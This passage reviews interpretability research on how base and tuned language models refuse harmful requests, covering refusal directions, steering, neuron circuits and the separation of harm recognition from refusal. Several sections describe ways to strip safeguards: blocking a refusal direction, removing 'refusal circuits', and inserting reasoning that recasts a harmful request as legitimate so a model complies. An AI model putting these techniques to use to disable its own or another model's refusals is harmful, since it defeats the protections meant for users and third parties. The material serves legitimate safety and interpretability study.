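| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 89% | 49% | 73% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 62% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 88% | 91% | 32% |

All four models refused unsafe requests far more often than safe ones with similar wording, so they had not just learned to refuse a fixed share of requests. In this setting, only Gemma 2 9B came close to the refusal rate of its version trained on pairs, so An and colleagues' claim that refusal rates approach those of ordinary instruction tuning does not hold for the other three. The gap also depends on the dataset. With LIMA's answers, Llama refused 85% of harmful requests after training on answers alone and 77% after training on pairs.

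Two details weaken the result somewhat. Gemma 2 9B already refused 74% of the unsafe XSTest requests, and 17% of the safe ones, after training on Alpaca answers with no added refusals, so the added refusals account for only part of the selectivity. The added refusals also include reasons, such as that the assistant can't help with violence towards animals, which reveal the kind of request being refused. The training data therefore contain information about which requests to refuse, although the model still has to recognize those requests.

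### Steering base models to reason

Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out long chains of steps before they answer, and they do much better than base models on hard mathematics. Developers train them either by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or by distillation, where a model imitates the text of a stronger one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models can already carry out the individual steps and that this training mostly teaches them when to use each one.

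They first sorted sentences from thinking models' reasoning into roughly 10 to 20 categories, based on the models' hidden states. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to continue with the thinking model's sentence. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen reasoning texts. In the final test, the base model writes the text while the thinking model processes the same text. A classifier on the thinking model's hidden states picks the category that should come next, and the matching vector steers the base model.

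The table below gives the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last column is the share of the gap between the base and thinking models that steering closed.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | R1 distilled | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
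| Qwen2.5 14B | R1 distilled | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The 91% is the best of these five results, and steering did almost nothing for Llama. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, steering closed 56.1% of Llama's gap and 57.9% of the gap between Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ-32B. The second figure means little because that gap was only 3.8 points, with the base model already solving 92.6% of the problems.

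Further tests on MATH500 of the pair with the 91% result give only limited support to the claim about timing. Qwen2.5 32B reached 76.8% with the general vector alone, a gain of 13.4 points compared with 21 for full steering. Choosing the categories at random gave 77.8%. Correct timing therefore added at most about 7 points, and most of the improvement came from a constant push towards writing like a thinking model.

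The thinking model also helped choose the tokens, as well as when to steer. At each steered token, the method tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. The method steered only 12% of tokens in this experiment, but a few well-chosen tokens can redirect a whole solution. Venhoff and colleagues respond to a related worry by pointing out that 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is right, and it shows that the base model did much of the mathematics itself, but it doesn't rule out help from the thinking model's choice of tokens.

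### A direction that works only after training

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one of these steps, backtracking, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the hidden states at layer 10 from around 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracks, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

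Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. The base model's direction had no significant component along the output directions for words like "wait", so it didn't work by simply raising their scores.

This is about as close as these experiments come to the control-only pattern. The base model has the direction, but only the tuned model's later layers turn it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues tested a single pair of models and call the result an existence proof. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which a base model might not write even if it did change course. The direction is also active throughout the reasoning model's text, including where no backtracking follows, so it may represent something more general,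 such as uncertainty.

Venhoff and colleagues found vectors that produce reasoning steps in base models, which seems to contradict Ward's result. The results probably differ because Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to have that effect, while Ward and colleagues took averages, which generally steer less well.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Venhoff and colleagues list several competing explanations for why thinking models succeed. The training may create new capabilities, it may teach a model to organize or reuse the ones it has, or the longer text may allow more computation on each problem.

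Repeated sampling offers a way to separate the first explanation from the others. If a base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of success per attempt, is 1%, the model looks incapable when tried once but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises p to 80%, it has made an existing ability reliable. If the base model never succeeds however often it tries, but the trained model usually does, a new ability is the more natural explanation.

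The test is not fully decisive. No affordable experiment can distinguish a p of one in a million from zero. When the answer is a small whole number, a model will reach it by luck given enough attempts, so researchers also have to check the reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model sometimes finds, so a new ability may develop through many small steps, each within reach of the model at that point.

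*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a minimal amount of supervised tuning, which taught only the structure of an answer, was enough to prepare OLMo 2 1B for reinforcement learning. This agrees with LIMA about format, but the model's reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning itself. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier comparisons of individual tokens suggested.

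### Where light elicitation falls short

Lin and colleagues themselves expected that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still need tuning. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues found that scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

Comparing answers by general quality can miss this shortfall. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-style model got many more problems wrong, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers to the mathematics model's. Win rates like those of LIMA and Hewitt and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a model answers in a helpful style than that it can do everything a fully tuned model can.

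The shortfall also varies by task. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, adding only the superficial part of alignment to a 7B base model lowered its toxicity score from 0.77 to zero, but raised its accuracy on school mathematics only from 3.7% to 14.0%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply one measure to both sides of the dispute: how long a program has to be to get a given performance out of a model. The program can contain training examples, weight changes or a prompt. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level.

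These lengths are upper limits, because no method can find the shortest program. A gigabyte-sized program might therefore reflect a poor search rather than a lot of missing information. The small numbers are safer evidence, because finding a short program that works proves that one exists.

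## Refusal in models that have had no safety training

Refusal separates recognizing a request from acting on it more clearly than most behaviors do. To refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a model has to encode which requests are harmful, and that encoding has to control whether it refuses. Refusals are also easy to count. If post-training adds only the link from the encoding to refusal, base models should already encode harmfulness along the same direction that makes a tuned model refuse.

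### A causal test in tuned models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 tuned models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, at every layer and at each chat template token after the request. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they used a separate set of requests to choose the one with the best effect on refusal.

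They then tested, on new requests, whether a model needs the direction to refuse. When they blocked it, so that hidden states could no longer vary along it, the tuned Llama 3 8B refused 1% of harmful requests instead of 95%. They also tested whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal by adding it while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

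An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". An answer without these phrases can still be harmless, so a safety classifier also judged the answers. The share it judged safe fell from 97% to 15% in Llama 3 8B. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that counting phrases is less reliable in reasoning models.

Blocking the direction changed little else. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point on average, except on a test of truthfulness that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when the user asked it to repeat one, so the intervention hadn't simply suppressed the words. When asked which of five requests it should accept, the model rejected the same three as before, although its reasons no longer made sense. This is only one example, but it suggests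 that a model can still pick out harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them.

The claim that refusal needs this direction is slightly too strong for Llama 2, because something else can also keep the model from complying. Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, asks for safe and ethical answers. With the direction blocked, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests when it had this prompt and 63% when it didn't. The same prompt made almost no difference to the Qwen models.

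### Reading the direction in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues checked whether the refusal direction exists before tuning. They ran four base models and their tuned versions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and measured the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the tuned model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones in both the base and tuned models. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

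A direction from the tuned model also separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model, which supports the shared-layout claim. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the direction may reflect vocabulary or topic rather than harmfulness.

The appendix also provides no evidence about control, since the researchers only read the base models' hidden states. They wrongly assumed there was no refusal to explain, writing that "base models do not refuse harmful requests".

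### Base models that refuse

In a later test with 100 harmful requests, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% of them on average, but only 3% of harmless requests. Their tuned versions refused 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. An answer counted as a refusal only if it began with a typical refusal phrase, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

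These base models refused harmful requests about 16 times as often as harmless ones, so some encoding related to harm already influenced their output. Tuning nearly doubled the refusal rate for harmful requests without raising it for harmless ones. This may help explain why, in earlier work by An and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B refused 74% of unsafe requests after training on ordinary answers with no added refusals.

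Steering gave stronger evidence. Adding a refusal direction, whether from the base model or its tuned version, raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, but also made them refuse harmless ones. In Gemma and Qwen, blocking either direction removed most refusals. So the tuned model's direction already controls refusal in these two base models, and tuning seems to strengthen an existing mechanism. Gemma 2 9B is also one of the base models in which Xu's analogy vector appeared to have almost no effect, so a base model's response to steering can depend heavily on which direction is used.

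Both models may have learned these refusals from ChatGPT's answers, which had spread across the web before the models were trained. Qwen's developers may also have included instruction data in its training. LLaMA 1 7B is a useful comparison because its web text predates ChatGPT.

LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT's answers can't be the only source of refusal. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its tuned version, Vicuna, wrote long moral explanations. Steering the base model with its own direction often made it say that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Many people on the web write that they are sorry but don't know how to help, and a base model can learn to refuse by imitating them.

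Blocking the refusal direction also gave a different result in LLaMA 1, with no significant effect on how often the base model refused. In Vicuna, blocking the model's own direction removed refusals, but blocking the base model's direction did not. Tuning therefore seems to have given Vicuna a new way to refuse. However, LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the request, so the absence of ChatGPT text may not explain the difference.

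### The same model with a different prompt

A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. Gemma 2 9B base mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when prompted with the tuned model's chat template. It gave usable answers after small changes to the template, including replacing the label "model" with "assistant". Qwen's base model gave usable answers with Qwen's own template.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a base model refuses. In an informal check, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant. When the prompt also included a short introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, often claiming it was unable to help. There is no matching figure for harmless requests, so the model may have started refusing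 everything.

When a prompt includes an "assistant", a base model predicts what such a character would write, and a polite assistant is more likely to refuse than, say, a criminal's accomplice. The refusal rate therefore reflects how the model expects the character to behave as well as the model's recognition of harm.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that a base model also refuses or complies in different ways depending on the first words of its answer, and that these patterns correspond to different types of training data. In experiments on reasoning, they showed that training data can cause a link between an opening and the behavior that follows it. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout OLMo 3 7B's midtraining data. After training on the edited data, the model solved 37.2% of a set of competition problems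 when its answers began with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data.

Developers can also put safety training into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. A released base model may therefore have had some safety training even without post-training.

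### Directions that transfer only one way

If tuning only strengthens the base model's refusal mechanism, the base model's refusal direction should also work in the tuned model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and the same Gemma and Qwen models. The table shows how often the tuned models refused.

| Tuned model | Harmful requests: unchanged | Own direction blocked | Base direction blocked | Harmless requests: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
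|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This is right for Gemma and Llama, where the base direction had little effect on the tuned model, but it fits Qwen much less well. In the tuned Qwen, blocking the base direction lowered refusals by 72 points, compared with 81 for the tuned model's own direction, so the tuned model still depends heavily on a direction that its base model had. Adding the base direction worked less well, but it still raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27%.

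In Gemma, the tuned model's refusal direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction barely affects the tuned model. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the hidden state be (a, b). For harmless requests it is (0, 0) in both models. For harmful requests it is (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 2) in the tuned model. Each model's refusal direction is its harmful state minus its harmless state, so the directions are also (1, 0) and (1, 2). The base model refuses if a is above 0.9, and the tuned model refuses if a + 3b is above 3.5.

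Adding the tuned direction to a harmless request in the base model gives a = 1, so the model refuses. Blocking the tuned direction on a harmful request changes the base model's state from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4), so it complies. In the tuned model, a harmful request scores 1 + 6 = 7. Blocking the base direction sets a to zero and leaves a score of 6, so the tuned model still refuses. Adding the base direction to a harmless request gives a score of only 1, so the model answers as usual.

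The tuned model in this example keeps what the base model had and adds a second, stronger signal. The base model refuses by only a narrow margin, so a direction that partly overlaps with its own refusal direction is enough to change the outcome. Changing the outcome in a base model that refuses about half the time is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than changing it in a tuned model that refuses almost always. If Gemma works like this, tuning did more than give an existing encoding control over the output.

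Some of the failures may simply reflect a poor direction. Blocking the base Llama's direction in the base Llama itself lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, so it can't be expected to affect refusal much in another model. This is less likely to explain the failure in Gemma, because blocking the base Gemma's own direction did remove refusals in the earlier test.

The researchers also added each direction at its original length, so, as in Xu's study, the base direction may have had a weaker effect only because it was shorter. But a direction's length doesn't affect blocking, so it can't explain Gemma's 87% refusal rate.

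Differences in format could matter more. Du and colleagues used each tuned model's own template and wrote separate templates for the base models. The base and tuned prompts were most alike for Qwen, which also had the best transfer. Wu and colleagues found that exchanging tool vectors between two models works less well when the models receive different formats.

Du and colleagues did find a direction separating true statements from false ones that transferred well from the base to the tuned model in both Llama and Mistral. They computed it from plain statements. In the tuned Llama, the base model's truthfulness direction changed true-or-false answers about as strongly as the tuned model's own, with effects within 0.04 of each other on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. So some of a base model's directions still work after tuning. But because the refusal test used different formats, the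 contrast doesn't prove that tuning changed refusal more than truthfulness.

### Old features in new situations

A tuned model could refuse along a different direction from the base model and still build that direction from parts the base model had. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, such as Python programming. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, allowing only 100 features at a time.

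They then applied these autoencoders to the tuned models without retraining them. The features missed about 5 percentage points more of the variation in the hidden states on chats than on web text, and switching from the base model to the tuned one added only another 2 to 3 points. The base model's features therefore describe the tuned model almost as well as they describe the base model on the same kind of text.

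But the base and tuned models use these features differently. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' hidden states clearly differed on the same text. Only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift and argue that tuning mainly changes when existing features become active.

The refusal test covers one model, Gemma 2 2B. For the base and tuned versions separately, it selected the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were in both sets, but two random sets of 64 from this collection would share 0.06 features on average, so the two versions do share some of the features that respond to harmful requests.

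They combined each set of features to approximate the tuned model's refusal direction and tested the results in the tuned model:

| | Features chosen in the base model | Features chosen in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests when blocked | about 70% | about 10% |
| Harmless requests refused when added | under 5% | about 50% |

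All of these features come from the base model's autoencoder, so the tuned model's refusal direction can get much of its effect from features that existed before tuning, though mostly not from those that responded to harmful requests in the base model. This could explain why the base direction fails in the larger Gemma model. Tuning may make harmful requests activate different existing features, which the base model used for something else.

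However, even the better set of features leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained in the reconstruction, and the missing part could include features that tuning created. The researchers also read the base model at a line break after the request but the tuned model at the end of its template, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from position and format.

### Refusal circuits in base models

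Directions describe what a hidden state contains, but they don't identify which parts of the network produce that content. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in three base models. On a dataset of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35% and Mistral 7B refused 16%.

The researchers left each model's weights unchanged and trained an on-off switch for every neuron in its feed-forward layers, the parts of a network that process each token separately. They trained the switches so that the model would refuse with only the selected neurons on and comply with only the remaining neurons on. The selected neurons, called "refusal circuits", made up less than 1% of the total. On new harmful requests, the models always refused with only the circuit's neurons on and never refused with those neurons off.

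These perfect scores are limited evidence. Llama 3 8B has about a million such neurons, and choosing among them is a form of training, so the method could have assembled a network that refuses instead of finding the one the base model normally uses. Yu and colleagues report the isolated circuits' refusal rates only for harmful requests, where a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%.

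Removing the circuits is a better test of what the base models use. On HarmBench, this raised the share of harmful answers from 48% to 91% in Llama, from 33% to 89% in Qwen and from 42% to 88% in Mistral. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. But the researchers had trained the rest of the network to comply, so some of the increase may come from the choice of switches.

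The circuits aren't unique either. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that shared only 26% of their combined neurons, though two random sets of this size would share less than 1%. Base models probably have several overlapping ways to produce a refusal.

Yu and colleagues then did safety training that changed only the neurons in a base model's circuit. Over four runs with Llama, 5.5% of answers on HarmBench were harmful after this training, compared with 20.3% after training the same number of random neurons and about 50% before any safety training. Training the circuit therefore worked better, as one would expect if tuning can build on what the base model already has, but training random neurons also helped a lot. In Qwen, preference training reduced harmful answers to zero with either set of neurons.

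Tuning may well start from the base model's mechanism, but the circuits also changed during ordinary safety training. Yu and colleagues started each search from the circuit they had found at the previous checkpoint, and the overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. After several training steps, the overlap with the base model's circuit was about 60%.

### How many directions?

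The tests that move directions between models are based on the assumption that each model has one refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions might work too. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found families of such directions, which form cones in the space of hidden states. Any positively weighted mixture of two directions in a cone is also in the cone, so a cone with two different refusal directions contains infinitely many. *Minionese* also describes evidence for a separate harmfulness direction.

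*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three tuned models. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for any two kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

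Joad and colleagues compare the 11 directions to a single control knob, because adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. Adding a direction more strongly made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

The evidence that the directions act as a single control on refusal is weaker at the highest strengths, because almost every direction then made the models refuse nearly everything. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average for the same set of harmless requests, so part of their common effect could come from moving away from that average. This shared average should also have made the directions more alike, so their low cosines are more convincing.

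Blocking a direction showed clearer differences. According to Joad and colleagues, blocking the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30–50% in categories such as incomplete questions. They had built their test set so that the models refused half of the relevant requests before blocking, so in some categories blocking changed very little. Blocking a direction built from all 11 categories suppressed refusal more broadly.

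Even for harmful requests, blocking one direction doesn't always stop a model from refusing. Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Tulu project had tuned on example answers. Blocking that model's own refusal direction lowered its refusal rate only from 99% to 79%. Blocking the same direction in Meta's tuned version lowered the rate from 98% to 36%. The Tulu model may have other ways to refuse, or the method may have found a poor direction.

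If many directions can control refusal, a failed transfer is harder to interpret. The base and tuned models could share a family of directions, and a difference in means could yield a different member in each. A low cosine between these two directions would then be weak evidence that tuning changed the mechanism. Researchers would have to compare the families in both versions of a model to find out, but Joad and colleagues studied only tuned models.

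## From recognizing harm to refusing

Moving a refusal direction between models doesn't show whether it encodes the harmfulness of the request, which a base model may also detect, or the refusal itself, which is much more common in tuned models. Researchers can tell these apart in tuned models because those models process several fixed tokens between the request and the answer.

When a user asks a tuned model how to make a bomb, a readout at the request's last token can identify the request as harmful. The template tokens that follow are the same for every request, but their hidden states can depend on the text before them. A readout at the last template token can predict whether the model will refuse. The hidden state at that token also determines the first word of the answer, and if that word is "Sorry", a refusal usually follows.

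### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found this sequence in tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. (This is not the Zhao who tested URIAL.) They had noticed that tuned models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request, so those tokens probably help produce the refusal.

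Tuned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a readout that separates the two groups could be tracking either harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at cases where the models mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At each token, they compared the hidden states in these cases with those for harmful requests the models refused and harmless ones they answered.

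| Mistake | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

The hidden states group by harmfulness at the request's last token and by the model's response at the template's last token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers another explanation, that the template's last token still encodes harmfulness but the model has misjudged how harmful the request is. The table alone can't rule this out.

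The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions have different effects.

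To separate recognizing harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues put the request into a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "Certainly" normally opens a helpful answer and "No" a refusal, so in this test judging the request harmful favors "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favors "No".

| The user wants to make | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
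|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| A bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | Added: No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer "Certainly" when asked whether a cake could cause harm. "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word, so the direction can't be producing this answer by raising the scores of refusal words. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgment.

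The result of adding the refusal direction is less informative for the cake, because the answer was already "No" and a push towards refusal words would keep it there. The bomb is a better test. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly", but the model switched to "No". The direction therefore seems to push the model towards negative answers whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. This is slightly stronger than the test supports, because a strong push towards "No" would hide any change in judgment. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

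The separation also appears in other models, although its size varies. *HARC* (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, and in Llama 3.1 8B they differed most in the late layers. The causal result is less consistent across models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the question test and found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in the tuned Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% in the first test but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same length.

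Zhao and colleagues showed that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps in tuned models. They didn't study base models, so their results don't show which of these steps a base model already has.

### Measuring recognition and the writing of refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their tuned versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, they looked separately at attention and the feed-forward part (MLP). Each of these two parts adds a vector, called an update, to the hidden state.

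To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only one part's update. The requests came from JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure. They trained the probe on 70 pairs and tested it on the other 30.

To measure refusal, they applied the model's output weights to the hidden state h, which gives a score z for every word, and compared two lists of eight words:

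E(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

The sum over r covers refusal words such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", and the sum over c covers compliance words such as "Sure", "Here" and "First". The researchers measured how much refusal an update writes by the change it causes in E. Some updates might raise E for every request, so the researchers subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones.

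For example, suppose an update raises E from −2 to 1 on a harmful request and from −2 to −1.5 on a harmless one. The update adds 3 units of refusal for the harmful request and 0.5 for the harmless one, a difference of 2.5.

Probes worked better on attention updates than on feed-forward updates in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. Adding early attention updates also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the hidden state, while adding feed-forward updates made almost no difference. In all 18 tuned models, however, the feed-forward parts added more of the refusal signal in total than attention did, mostly near the end of the network.

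This pattern depends partly on the measure. A measure based on output weights can only detect refusal once the network has converted it into scores for words, which tends to happen late. Wu and colleagues found that middle layers can carry information about the right tool that such a measure misses. So the middle layers could determine whether the network refuses, and the late feed-forward parts could just convert the result into word scores.

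### What post-training adds

Probes detected harmful requests about as well in the base models as in the tuned ones, though probes on feed-forward updates did slightly worse after tuning. The total amount that the feed-forward layers wrote toward refusal rose after tuning in all 18 pairs of base and tuned models, while the amount that attention wrote rose in only 12.

The feed-forward updates also became more consistent and more specific to refusal after tuning. Updates that lowered the refusal score cancelled 78% of what the others added in base models, but only 32% in tuned models. The researchers repeated the measurement with 16 sets of random words in place of the refusal and compliance lists. Feed-forward parts in base models wrote about as much towards the refusal words as towards random ones (a ratio of 1.1), while those in tuned models wrote 4.2 times as much towards the refusal words.

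These comparisons used the chat template for tuned models but not for base models. Weng and colleagues therefore gave the base and tuned versions of six models the same plain prompt. The table shows how much the feed-forward parts wrote toward refusal in total, and how much of the positive writing came from the last quarter of the network.

| Model | Writing: base | Writing: tuned | Last quarter: base | Last quarter: tuned |
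|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Refusal writing increased in all six pairs, so the chat template can't explain the whole increase. In the main comparison, the median share of refusal writing from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Refusal writing moved towards the last layers in only two of these six pairs, so that shift may depend on the template.

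Gemma 2 9B gained only about a quarter, which fits the earlier finding that its base version already refuses harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B base also often wrote refusals before tuning. In these models, post-training strengthened an existing link between harm and refusal.

The word list could exaggerate the increase, because tuned models often open a refusal with "I", while a base model might refuse in a way the list misses. Weng and colleagues tried three other lists on three models, and refusal writing was higher after tuning every time. However, one of these lists uses typical refusal openings and the other two come from tuned models' answers, so all three might also miss a base model's way of refusing.

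The recognition result needs more caution because the researchers didn't repeat it with identical prompts. A probe can also succeed without the model recognizing harm. In an exploratory report on 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that simple harm directions reached an AUC of about 0.9 near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing, probably because a few telltale words were enough. When a language model reworded the test requests, the AUC was only 0.6–0.8 at early checkpoints and rose gradually over training.

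*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a readout of ten categories of harm had an average AUC of 0.90 after the first layer and only 0.94 at the later layer chosen. Word cues may also explain this result. JailbreakBench's matched pairs reduce this problem, but the requests in each pair still differ in the words that make one of them harmful. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much those words contribute.

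### Testing the link between the two

Finding recognition in attention and refusal in the feed-forward parts doesn't show that one leads to the other. Weng and colleagues tested this by copying attention updates from a harmful request into the run on its harmless counterpart, at the token just before the answer. They repeated this while resetting selected later feed-forward updates to their original values. If those parts turn the copied information into a refusal, resetting their updates should cancel the effect. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests were refused with reasoning switched off.

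| Tuned model | Unchanged | Attention updates copied | Copied, with feed-forward updates reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The first three models behave as predicted. In a further test on them, resetting feed-forward updates removed 27–83% of the change in the refusal score. Resetting attention updates in the same layers removed at most 19% and sometimes made the change larger. Resetting a random set of later feed-forward updates also removed 30–84%, which suggests that many feed-forward updates contribute.

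In Qwen 3.5 9B, copying the attention updates didn't increase refusals, so the account may not apply to every architecture. The experiment also used only tuned models, so it doesn't show whether a base model's attention updates carry the information a tuned model needs to refuse.

### When the model reasons before answering

Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models as they produced the long reasoning text that comes between a request and its answer. Probes could detect harmful requests at every point tested, though less well in the middle of the reasoning. The feed-forward layers contributed little to refusal a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Just before the answer, their contribution jumped to a median of 16.8, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was switched off.

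The measure compares words like "Sorry" and "Sure", which a model has little reason to write while reasoning. It therefore shows when the refusal turns into words, but the model may have settled on refusing earlier. With reasoning on, the number of refused harmless requests changed by at most two in 100 when attention updates were copied just before the answer, probably because the text already written had largely determined the response.

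Reblitz-Richardson shows more directly that reasoning text can determine the response in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Inserted reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful made the model refuse in all seven cases. Reasoning that described a harmful request as legitimate made it comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when repeated.

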